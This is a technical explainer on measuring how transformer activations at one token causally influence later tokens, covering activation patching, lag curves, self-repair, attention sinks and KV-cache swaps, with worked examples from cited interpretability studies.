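# Measuring the delayed causal influence of transformer activations across token positions

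## How a state at one token can affect a later one

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it and runs the model again. At each token the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of these still matter many tokens later. For example, a name in the first line of a story can determine which pronoun the model predicts two pages later. The delayed causal influence of an activation is the difference it makes to what the model computes or predicts at a later token.

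Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, measure this influence in several ways. Some change an activation and observe the later output. Others take derivatives or apply statistics that neuroscientists developed for recordings of brain activity. The influence these methods can find depends on the paths that the architecture provides.

### The grid of positions and layers

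We can picture the model's computation as a grid, with a column for each token position, numbered from left to right, and a row for each layer, numbered from the bottom up. The vector at position t after layer l is h(l, t). In the bottom row, h(0, t) is the embedding of the token at position t. The model learns one embedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. It computes its probabilities for the token at position t + 1 from h(L, t) in the top row, where L is the number of layers.

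The vectors in one column make up the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to it. That output stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so a state from layer 5 may still be largely intact at layer 20 of the same column.

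A layer consists of an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write the layer as two additions, which in the notation above are:

> u(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attention[ h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) ]
>
> h(l, t) = u(l, t) + MLP[ u(l, t) ]

Other columns appear only inside the attention term.

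### Attention, masking and the cache

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the (normalized) stream vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v for that position. To update position t, the head compares the query at t with the key at each position s up to and including t, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

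> w(t, s) = exp( q(t)·k(s) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(t)·k(r) / √d ), with the sum over all r ≤ t

Here d is the length of a key. The head then averages the values v(s) with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at t. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from the stream of one token to the stream of another.

The restriction to positions s ≤ t is called causal masking. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) states formally that, under this restriction, the output at position i depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to i, so a token cannot influence outputs at earlier positions.

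Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that a state at one token position can affect a state at another only through attention, and they checked the proof in the formal language Lean. If no chain of nonzero attention weights leads from an earlier position to a later one, the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one is exactly zero. Their argument starts from a single head, whose output at position t can depend on the state at an earlier position s in two ways. The state's value enters the head's average with weight w(t, s), and its key shifts weight towards or away from s. The derivative through the key also contains w(t, s) as a factor, so if the head puts no weight on s, a small change to the state at s does not affect the output at t through either the value or the key.

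Masking also prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values the model has already computed for earlier positions. Programs that generate text therefore store these keys and values in a KV cache and compute only one new column per token. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares the cache to a series of memory blocks, one per layer, with a cell for each position. At each layer, the model writes to the current position's cell and then reads that layer's cells for all positions so far. In a standard transformer, only the cache and the generated token carry information from one column to the next.

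### Why influence has to move up a layer

The layer equations imply that a state at layer l can affect a later position only at layers above l, unless it changes a token that the model goes on to generate. Suppose an experimenter changes h(l, t). The other vectors in row l and all vectors in lower rows stay the same, because the model computes them from rows below l. The change can first appear in row l + 1, the lowest row that takes row l as input, at position t and any position to its right. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call states like h(l, t) "depth-frozen", meaning that they remain in the cache, but only at the level that produced them.

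Influence needs at least one layer for each move to a later position. A state at layer l has L − l layers above it, so its influence can move between positions at most L − l times within the network. A state at layer L − 1 can therefore influence later positions only through the final layer, and a state at layer L cannot influence them at all, because no attention layer comes after it. Tang and Lu (2026) make the related point in *Turbo Connection* that the longest path through a standard transformer has L steps, however long the text is.

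nostalgebraist traces the rule to the way developers train these models. If the bottom of one column needed the top of the column before it, a computer would have to finish the columns one after another. Under the actual rule it can process a whole text row by row, with all positions in parallel, and obtain the same result as it would token by token. Experimenters benefit too, because they can feed a finished text through the model in one pass and recover the states that arose during generation. When Xu and colleagues compared attention statistics from the two procedures, they agreed to within 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

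Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers x, where the correct answer at some positions was a sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. After the first layer, the state at each position correlated with sin(10x) for that position's own number but not for earlier numbers. After the second layer, it also correlated with the values of sin(10x) from all ten preceding positions. This is consistent with the model computing each sine in the first layer and combining the results at later positions in the second.

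For looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times at each position, the rule counts layers as executed, which may be more than the number the developer lists. This difference is relevant to closed models. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports of such a design at OpenAI. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

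Other designs break the rule by letting a top-layer state affect the lowest layers one token later without changing any text. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues mixes the top vector at one position into the input of the next. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every part of a layer read the preceding position's outputs at the same depth and above.

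Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary from token to token. Each token sets how fast the older contents of that summary fade. Xu and colleagues show that a token can in this way change what information remains from earlier positions, regardless of how strongly any later position reads the token itself.

### Direct reads, relays and generated text

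In a standard transformer, influence can travel by three routes from a source position t to a reading position t + k, where k is the lag.

A direct read takes one attention step. Later layers may first transform the state at position t, and then attention in some layer above l carries information from it to position t + k. With full attention, this can happen at any lag.

A relay takes two or more attention steps, so it needs at least two layers above the source state. A position between the source and the reading position picks up the information, and the reading position then reads it from there in a higher layer. The number of possible relays grows with the lag, while the number of possible direct reads does not. For example, if there are 20 layers above the source state and the lag is 100 tokens, the influence can cross directly in any of the 20 layers, ignoring the division into heads.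 A relay with one stop can use any of 99 intermediate positions and 190 pairs of layers, which gives 18,810 paths. Most of these paths probably carry almost no influence. *Information Flow Routes* (2024), which treats the grid as a graph with token representations as nodes, starts from the expectation that only a small part of the graph matters for any one prediction. On the open model Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that direct reads carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a piece of the prompt.

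The remaining route is through generated text. The changed state alters the model's probabilities, the program picks a different token, and that token's embedding enters at the bottom of a new column. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe hidden paths on the grid as going only up or to the right. Only a generated token can carry information back down, where it can pass through the layers again. Wang and colleagues note that one token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. This is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The effect can still be very large, because one different word early in an answer may change everything after it.

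### How far a sliding window reaches

Some models save memory by letting a layer attend only to the most recent W positions, including the current one. A direct read then spans at most W − 1 tokens, so any influence at a longer lag that stays inside the network must be relayed through positions in between.

DeLise and Cromelin derive the greatest distance such relays can cover. Before any attention layer, a state depends only on its own token, so the reach is zero. Each layer can draw on states W − 1 positions further back, and those states already contain whatever the layer below gathered. The reach grows by W − 1 per layer, and after L layers it is

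> L(W − 1)

With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, the final state at a position can depend on a token 131,040 positions earlier. By the same argument, a state at layer l can affect positions up to (L − l)(W − 1) tokens later, since only the layers above it can carry its effect forward. The formula assumes that every layer has a window. A single full-attention layer removes the limit for any state below it. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, has one such layer after every three layers with windows of 2,048 tokens.

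The formula gives the largest possible dependence, but a trained model may use very little of it. In one test, DeLise and Cromelin checked whether models could identify a code word just after it had dropped out of a 512-token cache. Muse Glimmer identified it in all 100 trials, while the small Qwen2.5-0.5B identified it in 32, when 25 would be expected by chance.

### The quantity to measure

Xu and colleagues proved that attention weights, though easy to record, cannot serve as a measure of influence. A head may put almost all its weight on a position and have no net effect, for instance because a second head with the same weights adds the opposite vector. They also constructed a head whose weight on the source was only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, yet a different state at the source would have drawn nearly all the weight and flipped the predicted token. The earlier result about zero derivatives does not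 apply to this change because it concerns only very small changes, and this one was large.

The alternative is to define influence by intervention. Choose a source state h(l, t), a replacement value h′, and an output Y at position t + k. The output might be the log-probability of a particular token, or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability. The effect at lag k is

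> E(k) = Y(t + k) with h(l, t) set to h′, minus Y(t + k) in the unmodified run

Plotting the size of E(k) against k gives a lag curve. Each curve is specific to one layer, replacement value, output and text, and changing any of them can change the curve. Statisticians write an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing X at that value. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a set of course notes on locating causes inside networks, defines the average causal effect as E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)], where E is the expected value and X can be any component's activation.

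The total effect of changing the state at position t is the resulting difference at position t + k when the model recomputes everything after the change. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same change but holds all positions between t and t + k at their values from the unmodified run, so the change can reach t + k only through a direct read from t. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the state at t at its original value and sets the positions in between to the values they would have had after the change.

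The course notes from Northeastern University give the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is exact when the contributions add, but it can fail when they multiply. For example, suppose b = 0.5a and y = a × b. Raising a from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 0.5 on y, but the direct effect is 0 with b held at 0, and the indirect effect is 0 with a held at 0. The sum can also fail in a real transformer, because attention multiplies weights by values and both can depend on the source.

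The effect of the source also depends on how the later text is chosen. Under fixed text, also known as teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the same later tokens in both runs, so the source can affect later positions through direct reads and relays but not through generated text. Fixed text also allows a check of the experimenter's code. Replacing the top-layer state h(L, t) of a standard transformer must leave every later position exactly as it was, so if any of them changes, the code has a bug.

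In free generation, the model samples its own later tokens, and the change can act through all three routes. The two runs may then have different tokens at position t + k, and sampling adds randomness, so the experimenter has to average over many continuations. Fixed text is the right setting for studying how the network carries a state forward internally, and free generation shows how the change affects the text the model writes.

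### A toy example

A system with three numbers can show how direct and relayed effects combine. For a fixed text, position 1 holds a state a, position 5 holds a relay b = 0.5a, and position 9 holds the output y = 0.4a + 0.6b. The lag from a to y is 8 tokens. In a transformer, b would have to be at least one layer above a, and y at least one layer above b.

Raising a from 0 to 1 has the following effects, depending on what the experimenter does with b:

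| Intervention | a | b | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Change a and let b follow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 (total) |
| Change a and hold b at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 (direct) |
| Keep a at 0 and set b to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 (relayed) |

Because the system is linear, the direct effect of 0.4 and the relayed effect of 0.3 add up exactly to the total effect of 0.7. Raising b by one unit while holding a fixed changes y by 0.6. This is the influence of position 5 at a lag of 4 tokens, which is different from the 0.3 effect that a has on y through b.

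## Replacing an activation and measuring the effect at later tokens

Activation patching measures E(k) by replacing an activation with one from a second run of the same model on a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this over deleting activations because the experimenter can choose which information to change. For example, activations from a sentence about the Colosseum encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and much else. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence with the Louvre as the landmark changes the landmark and keeps the language the same.

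### The procedure

Suppose we want to know for how long a name at the start of a story affects the model's choice between "she" and "he". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the story with the name "Anna", and the experimenter saves the state at every layer and position.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the same story with "David" in place of "Anna", and the experimenter saves those states too.
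3. In the patched run, the model processes the "Anna" story again, but the experimenter replaces h(l, t), the layer-l state at the name, with the state from the "David" run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on it.

The two names must take up the same number of tokens, so that position t + k holds the same word in all three runs. The fixed text in between should not contain "she" or "he", because the model could infer the gender from the pronoun instead of the name.

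At each later position, the experimenter compares the patched run with the clean one. For a question about pronouns, a natural metric is the logit difference, the logit of "she" minus that of "he". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most because it captures partial effects and is close to linear in the residual stream. Probabilities respond less evenly, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead when a patch damages the model and pulls both logits towards the average, so each logit is worth checking separately.

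Most positions in a text have no natural pair of tokens to compare. For a scan over all lags, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more convenient:

> KL(k) = Σ p(v) log[ p(v) / p′(v) ], with the sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Here p and p′ are the clean and patched probabilities at position t + k. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It reflects every change, including changes unrelated to the name.

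### Lag curves and maps

A single patched run gives the effect at every later position, so it provides a complete lag curve for one source state. Averaging over many source positions and texts makes the curve less noisy.

To trace information on its way to a particular reading position, the experimenter fixes that position and repeats the patch at every combination of layer and earlier position. Researchers usually draw the results as a heatmap of position by layer. Each cell needs its own run, so a 60-layer model and a 100-token text require 6,000 runs per pair of texts. Gradient methods can approximate the whole map with much less compute.

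The architecture determines the bottom and top rows of the map. In row 0, only the changed word can have an effect, because every other embedding is the same in both texts. In row L, only the reading position can have an effect. Between these rows, the influence must move from the changed word's column to the reading position's column. If it passes through an intermediate position, that position's column also shows an effect.

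A patch at layer l cannot undo what attention in layers 1 to l has already copied to other positions. The effect may therefore shrink as the patch moves to higher layers at the source position because later positions already have the information, not because the information has stopped mattering.

### What each replacement estimates

The replacement value determines what an effect means.

| Replacement | What the experimenter does | What the effect estimates |
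|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sets the state to a vector of zeros | The difference between this state and no signal at all |
| Mean | Inserts the average state over a dataset | The contribution of whatever sets this text apart from the average |
| Noise | Adds random noise to the embeddings, then restores one clean state | Whether that state is enough to recover the original answer |
| Resampled, random text | Inserts the state from an unrelated text | The typical effect of exchanging this state for another real one |
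| Resampled, matched text | Inserts the state from a text with one difference | The effect of that difference |

Resampling from random texts takes many draws. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each replacement and still found that the effect varied substantially between prompts. When noise is used instead, the result can depend on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can recover the right answer even when no activations are restored.

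Zero looks like a neutral value, but it can amount to a very strong intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for a single neuron that takes one value on a true statement and another on a matched false one. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the false value minus the true one, then setting the neuron to v on the true statement gives a dose of

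> λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values for the true and false statements, and −1 swaps those values. Suppose the neuron is at 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −2, which goes past a swap. If the values are 3 and 2.8, setting it to zero is a dose of −29. The effects of zeroing the neuron in these two cases are therefore not comparable.

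### Restoring a state and corrupting it

Inserting the "David" state into the "Anna" run is called corrupting, and it tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the clean state. The experimenter can also insert the "Anna" state into the "David" run, which is called restoring, to test whether the clean state is enough to bring back the original behaviour. The two tests often give different results.

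Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there needs both words to predict "Prize". The altered text is two random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either embedding breaks the prediction, so this test identifies every part of the circuit. Restoring the head's output alone does not recover the prediction, because the embedding of "Peace" is still wrong. Restoring the neuron recovers it, but only because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head and the embeddings contributed.

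When either of two states is enough by itself, the results reverse. Restoring one recovers the behaviour, while corrupting one has no effect because the other is intact. For a lag curve, corrupting a state shows how long the model continues to depend on it, and restoring it shows how many tokens later that state alone can still produce the behaviour.

### Response matrices

An experimenter can also do without a second text and disturb a state slightly. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, multiplied the embedding at one position by 1 − ε, usually with ε = 0.05, and recorded how much the state at every later position changed. Repeating this for every position gives a response matrix, in which C(i, j) is the size of the change at position j after a disturbance at position i. Averaging along its diagonals gives a lag curve for a text of T tokens:

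> C̄(k) = Σ C(i, i + k) / (T − k), with the sum over all source positions i

Luick used sequences in which a block of 64 random tokens repeats. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, the curve fell from lag 0 and then rose to a sharp second peak at lag 63. A peak at this lag would be expected if the model predicts the second block by looking up the first, which is known as induction. At the position just before token i repeats, the model has to predict token i, which first appeared 63 positions earlier.

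In the early layers, the second peak was instead at lag 64, the distance from each token to its own repeat. It moved to lag 63 mostly between the 30th and 40th of the model's 52 sublayers (counting attention and MLP steps separately). GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same shift, at different depths.

The shape of the curve in Gemma-2-2B stayed the same for values of ε from 0.005 to 0.3, so the peak does not depend on the choice of ε within that range. However, Luick tested only random tokens. Also, the method measures changes in the states, which can be large without much effect on the prediction.

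Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, extended the idea to sources at any layer. They added a small vector to a state in GPT-2-style models, measured the change in all later states, and averaged the changes for each layer and token distance from the source. The response was strongest near the source. On a repetitive list of facts, it recurred at the period of the repetition. They also tested whether the effects scale with the size of the disturbance and whether the effects of two disturbances add up. At the site they tested, departures from linearity were mostly below 20% for small disturbances and grew for larger ones. Replacing a state with one from another text may be a much larger disturbance, so a response matrix cannot replace patching with real states.

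### Rhyme planning in three model families

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to find where language models store a rhyme before they write it. They gave a model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let it write the second line. A simple classifier could predict the upcoming rhyme word from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but this does not show that the models use that state.

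They therefore took five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, for example "fright" and "fear". They replaced the state at either the last word or the newline with the state from the other line, one layer at a time. The models then generated 20 second lines per pair. They measured the corrupt-rhyme rate, which is the share of second lines that rhymed with the inserted word. In one successful case, the first line still ended in "fright", but the model ended the second line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

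In Gemma-3-27B, the position where patching was effective depended on the layer. Patches at the last word worked well in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the newline became more effective around the same layer and peaked at layer 33, with a rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The most plausible explanation is that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline, and from there to the second line.

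In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. Patching the last word still had an effect, with peak rates of 0.74 and 0.86. Ma and Rui describe this effect as uniformly high across the layers, but that must exclude the top layer, where a patch cannot affect later positions.

They also patched all layers of one position at once:

| Model | Last word | Newline |
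|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because a change at the last word also changes what the newline receives, so the two effects overlap. Ma and Rui write that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose interval for the newline excludes zero, but the 7% rates for three Qwen3 models have intervals from 3% to 14%. Some of these rhymes may be accidental, since Qwen3-0.6B reached 7% at the newline but only 1% at the last word, where the rhyme must come from.

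To find the heads that move the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching the top five gave a rate of 46%. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded these five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise clean run. The rate was 57%, or 90% of the peak for the whole newline state. Random sets of heads gave a rate of zero.

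As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the state with an all-zero vector or with the state from an unrelated sentence. Both gave rates near zero, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general. They report these controls only for the last word. As a further check, they added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the state, which produced the same shift to the newline, with rates of 0.85 to 0.95 between layers 30 and 40.

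The shift in Gemma-3-27B is therefore well supported, but its exact size is uncertain because the estimate comes from five pairs. At layer 33, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The models also generated freely, and the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, so part of the effect may have passed through the words in between. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally uses rhyme information from the newline or does so only when someone inserts a state from another run. Changing the last word while holding the newline at its clean state would help decide this.

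### Self-repair

A small patching effect does not always mean a small contribution, because later components may compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the predicted token's logit, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses offset about 70% of the drop in the logit, so the measured effect was about 30% of what the layer had contributed.

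Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They measured it by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

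Normalization may have caused 30% of this repair. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, which scales up everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, as much as the repair in the example above. Holding the divisor at its value from the clean run removes this part of the repair.

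Because other components can repair the effect of a removal, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing components in combination. The main test was a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and has to name Mary. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output. The logit difference between the names was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss.

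Gong and colleagues removed each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them gone, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

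Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the dose applied to the most important neurons and measured how later components responded. The contributions of 68 of 81 components changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these 68, 52 opposed the important neurons, and many did so even in the intact model. On this account, removing a neuron only removes what the later components were already opposing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a consistent result. In the task with the two names, two heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name accounted for 39% of the repair.

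A linear response is hard to reconcile with a backup mechanism that activates only after a failure, though Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, at one answer position. They attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies examined different components and used different interventions. Patching at several strengths is more informative than a single deletion because it shows whether the response is gradual or sudden.

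None of these studies reports how self-repair varies with lag. With a longer lag, other components could compensate at more positions, so the measured effect might fall even if the model still uses the source state. Holding later components at their clean values would show how much of the fall comes from compensation.

### Copies at several positions

A model may also store the same information at more than one position. If both the name "Anna" and the comma after it carry the gender, corrupting either one alone has no effect, and a map made by corrupting one cell at a time will show neither.

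One remedy is to restore activations instead of corrupting them, because a single clean copy is then enough. Another is to patch several positions together, starting with a whole phrase and then narrowing the range. A third, adapted from Gong and colleagues, is to corrupt the name first and then test whether corrupting the comma has a larger effect than it did with the name intact.

Testing parts one at a time can miss their combined effect. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found no measurable effect for any single head at the newline, even though five heads together produced most of the effect of the whole state.

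### Unnatural states and misaligned texts

Replacing an activation with one the model never produces by itself can disrupt later tokens without revealing anything about the information at the source. Taking the replacement from a real, closely matched text reduces this risk. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that an effect should exceed those of matched controls on data not used to choose the component. In its worked example, the five heads with the largest effects in one half of the data had clearly larger effects in the other half than 1,000 random draws of control heads. For a lag curve, a suitable control is a change of the same size in a random direction at the same position.

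Texts of different lengths cause another error, because the same position number then refers to different words. The course notes from Northeastern University give the example of "France" and "The United States of America". Using names with the same number of tokens solves the problem within one model, but tokenizers differ between models. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following newline as one token, while Gemma-3 splits them. Ma and Rui counted positions from the newline and checked which token each number referred to. If they had used the position just before the newline in every model, they would have patched the comma in Gemma-3-27B, where the effect was near zero at every layer.

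### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, even when that token has little to do with the prediction. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker. They argue that sinks let a head do almost nothing when it has nothing to contribute. In one head of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes, the marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it barely changed the residual stream.

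Removing a sink can therefore have a large effect that has little to do with the information it carries. Attention weights sum to one, so if a head that puts 80% of its weight on the sink loses access to it, the weights on all other positions grow fivefold. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word elsewhere in the text disturbed the other states much more. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that all the Gemma models tested also predicted text less well without the marker.

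This evidence is indirect because neither study measured a lag curve, but the first token could distort one badly. Only the earliest positions can serve as sources at the longest lags, so a single sink can dominate that end of an averaged curve and make the model's memory look exceptionally long.

Resampling avoids the problem for the marker itself. The marker's state depends on no other token, so it is identical in any two texts that begin with the marker, and swapping them has no effect. Zeroing that state, however, may disrupt every later position.

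Leaving out position 1 is not always enough. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the token at position 16 and found a sink at the marker's new position, but the ordinary token now at position 1 also attracted attention. An intervention can also create a sink. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the token at index 10 became a sink in Llama-2 when the experimenters stopped it from attending to earlier tokens. Anyone who blocks attention should therefore recheck the attention weights afterwards.

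Some sinks also carry information that later tokens need. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports a controlled model in which deleting the values at the sinks disrupted the task, but deleting values at other positions did not. Replacing a second-layer sink's value with one from another example transferred that example's content to the later tokens. Excluding every sink from a lag curve would discard this influence, so it is safer to plot sinks separately and test them with values from other texts.

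## Replacing the cached keys and values

Patching the residual stream changes a state and lets the model recompute the keys and values that depend on it. An experimenter can also change the keys and values directly. In a standard transformer, a source state can affect later positions only through generated text or through the source position's entries in the KV cache.

### What a cache swap changes

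Layer m computes its key and value at position t from h(m−1, t). Replacing a residual-stream state therefore changes the cache entries in every layer above it, while a cache swap can change a single layer:

| | Replacing h(l, t) | Replacing the layer-m key and value at t |
|---|---|---|
| Cache entries at t | Layers l + 1 to L change | Only layer m changes |
| Prediction made at t | Can change | Stays the same |
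| States at later positions | Can change from row l + 1 upwards | Can change from row m upwards |

An experimenter can replace h(l, t), save the resulting keys and values at position t in layers l + 1 to L, and insert all of them into an otherwise clean run. Every later position then behaves as if the experimenter had replaced h(l, t) itself. The experimenter can also insert the entries from only some layers, or insert only the keys or only the values.

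The measured effect also depends on when the swap happens. If it happens before the model processes the later tokens, the model computes their entries using the new ones, so the effect includes relays. If it happens after the model has processed the whole prompt, the entries between the source and the end of the prompt still contain information from the old state, so the effect excludes relays through those tokens. In the toy example with three numbers, replacing a before the model computes b changes y by 0.7, but replacing it afterwards changes y by only 0.4.

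The difference can be much larger in practice. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) studied prompts in which one field determines a decision. Across four model families, the field's own keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision, because the models had already stored the conclusion in the keys and values of later tokens. Editing only the field's keys and values had no effect when the model answered immediately. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing first, the same edit corrected the decision, presumably because the reasoning tokens attended to the field again.

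### Moving keys between positions

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. If q and k are the vectors before rotation and R(n) is the rotation for n positions, the attention score becomes

> q(t)ᵀ R(s − t) k(s) / √d

The score depends on the distance between the two positions, not on where they are in the text. But the cache stores keys that the model has already rotated. In an example from *KVBoost* (2026), a key computed at position 50 needs to be rotated by another 1,000 positions to be reused at position 1,050. Without this rotation, the model would compute the score for a query at position 1,060 as if the key were 1,010 tokens away instead of 10. The same problem arises whenever the donor text, which supplies the entries, has a different number of tokens before the swapped position than the recipient text.

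Rotating a moved key corrects only its position. *PatchKV* (2026) points out that the key's content still reflects the text that preceded it in the donor run. The value also reflects that text, though it has no rotation to correct. The resulting error can be small. Li moved precomputed passages into new contexts in twelve models, and the logits had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those from a full recomputation. The error could still hide a weak effect at the lower end of this range.

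Moving entries within the cache's memory does not change their positions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, shuffled the cached entries of Llama-3.1-8B or shifted them by up to five places, and the model still wrote fluent, on-topic text. They interpret this as a failure to transfer a persona, but neither test inserted anything from the other persona. If the keys and values moved together, the shuffle may have had no effect, because each key keeps its rotation and a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms.

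### Swapping the cache at filler tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) used cache swaps to test whether a model can do useful computation at tokens without content. They asked DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and required an immediate answer. Accuracy was 54% without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer.

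The swap used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. It copied the keys and values at the dots, in every layer, from one question's run (the donor) into the other's (the recipient). With 100 dots, this raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among the recipient's predictions for the next token. The donor's answer became the top prediction in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of those where the donor had originally been right and the recipient wrong.

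The entries at the dots therefore contain information about the particular question, and the model uses it. The recipient could still attend to its own question directly, which may be why the answer rarely switched completely. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8% in layer 40 without filler, and was still 3–4% in that layer with filler.

Brauer and colleagues repeated the test with small systems of equations, where the model had to compute the intermediate value instead of recalling it. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The swap changed the recipient's answer in 34.7% of cases, to the donor's answer in 6.4% and to something else in 28.3%. Counting every changed answer would therefore greatly overstate how often the swap transferred the donor's result.

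Replacing the whole row does not show which dots mattered. To find out, Brauer and colleagues asked for the sum of two atomic numbers and used 50 dots, which took up 53 positions with the surrounding tokens. They applied the model's output layer to intermediate states, a technique known as the logit lens, and found 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable in more than 15% of examples. They then swapped different sets of positions between 405 pairs of questions that shared the second number:

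| Positions replaced | Number of positions | Improvement in the donor answer's rank | Donor's answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filler | 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First number readable | 12 | 65 places | 4.4% |
| All others | 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |

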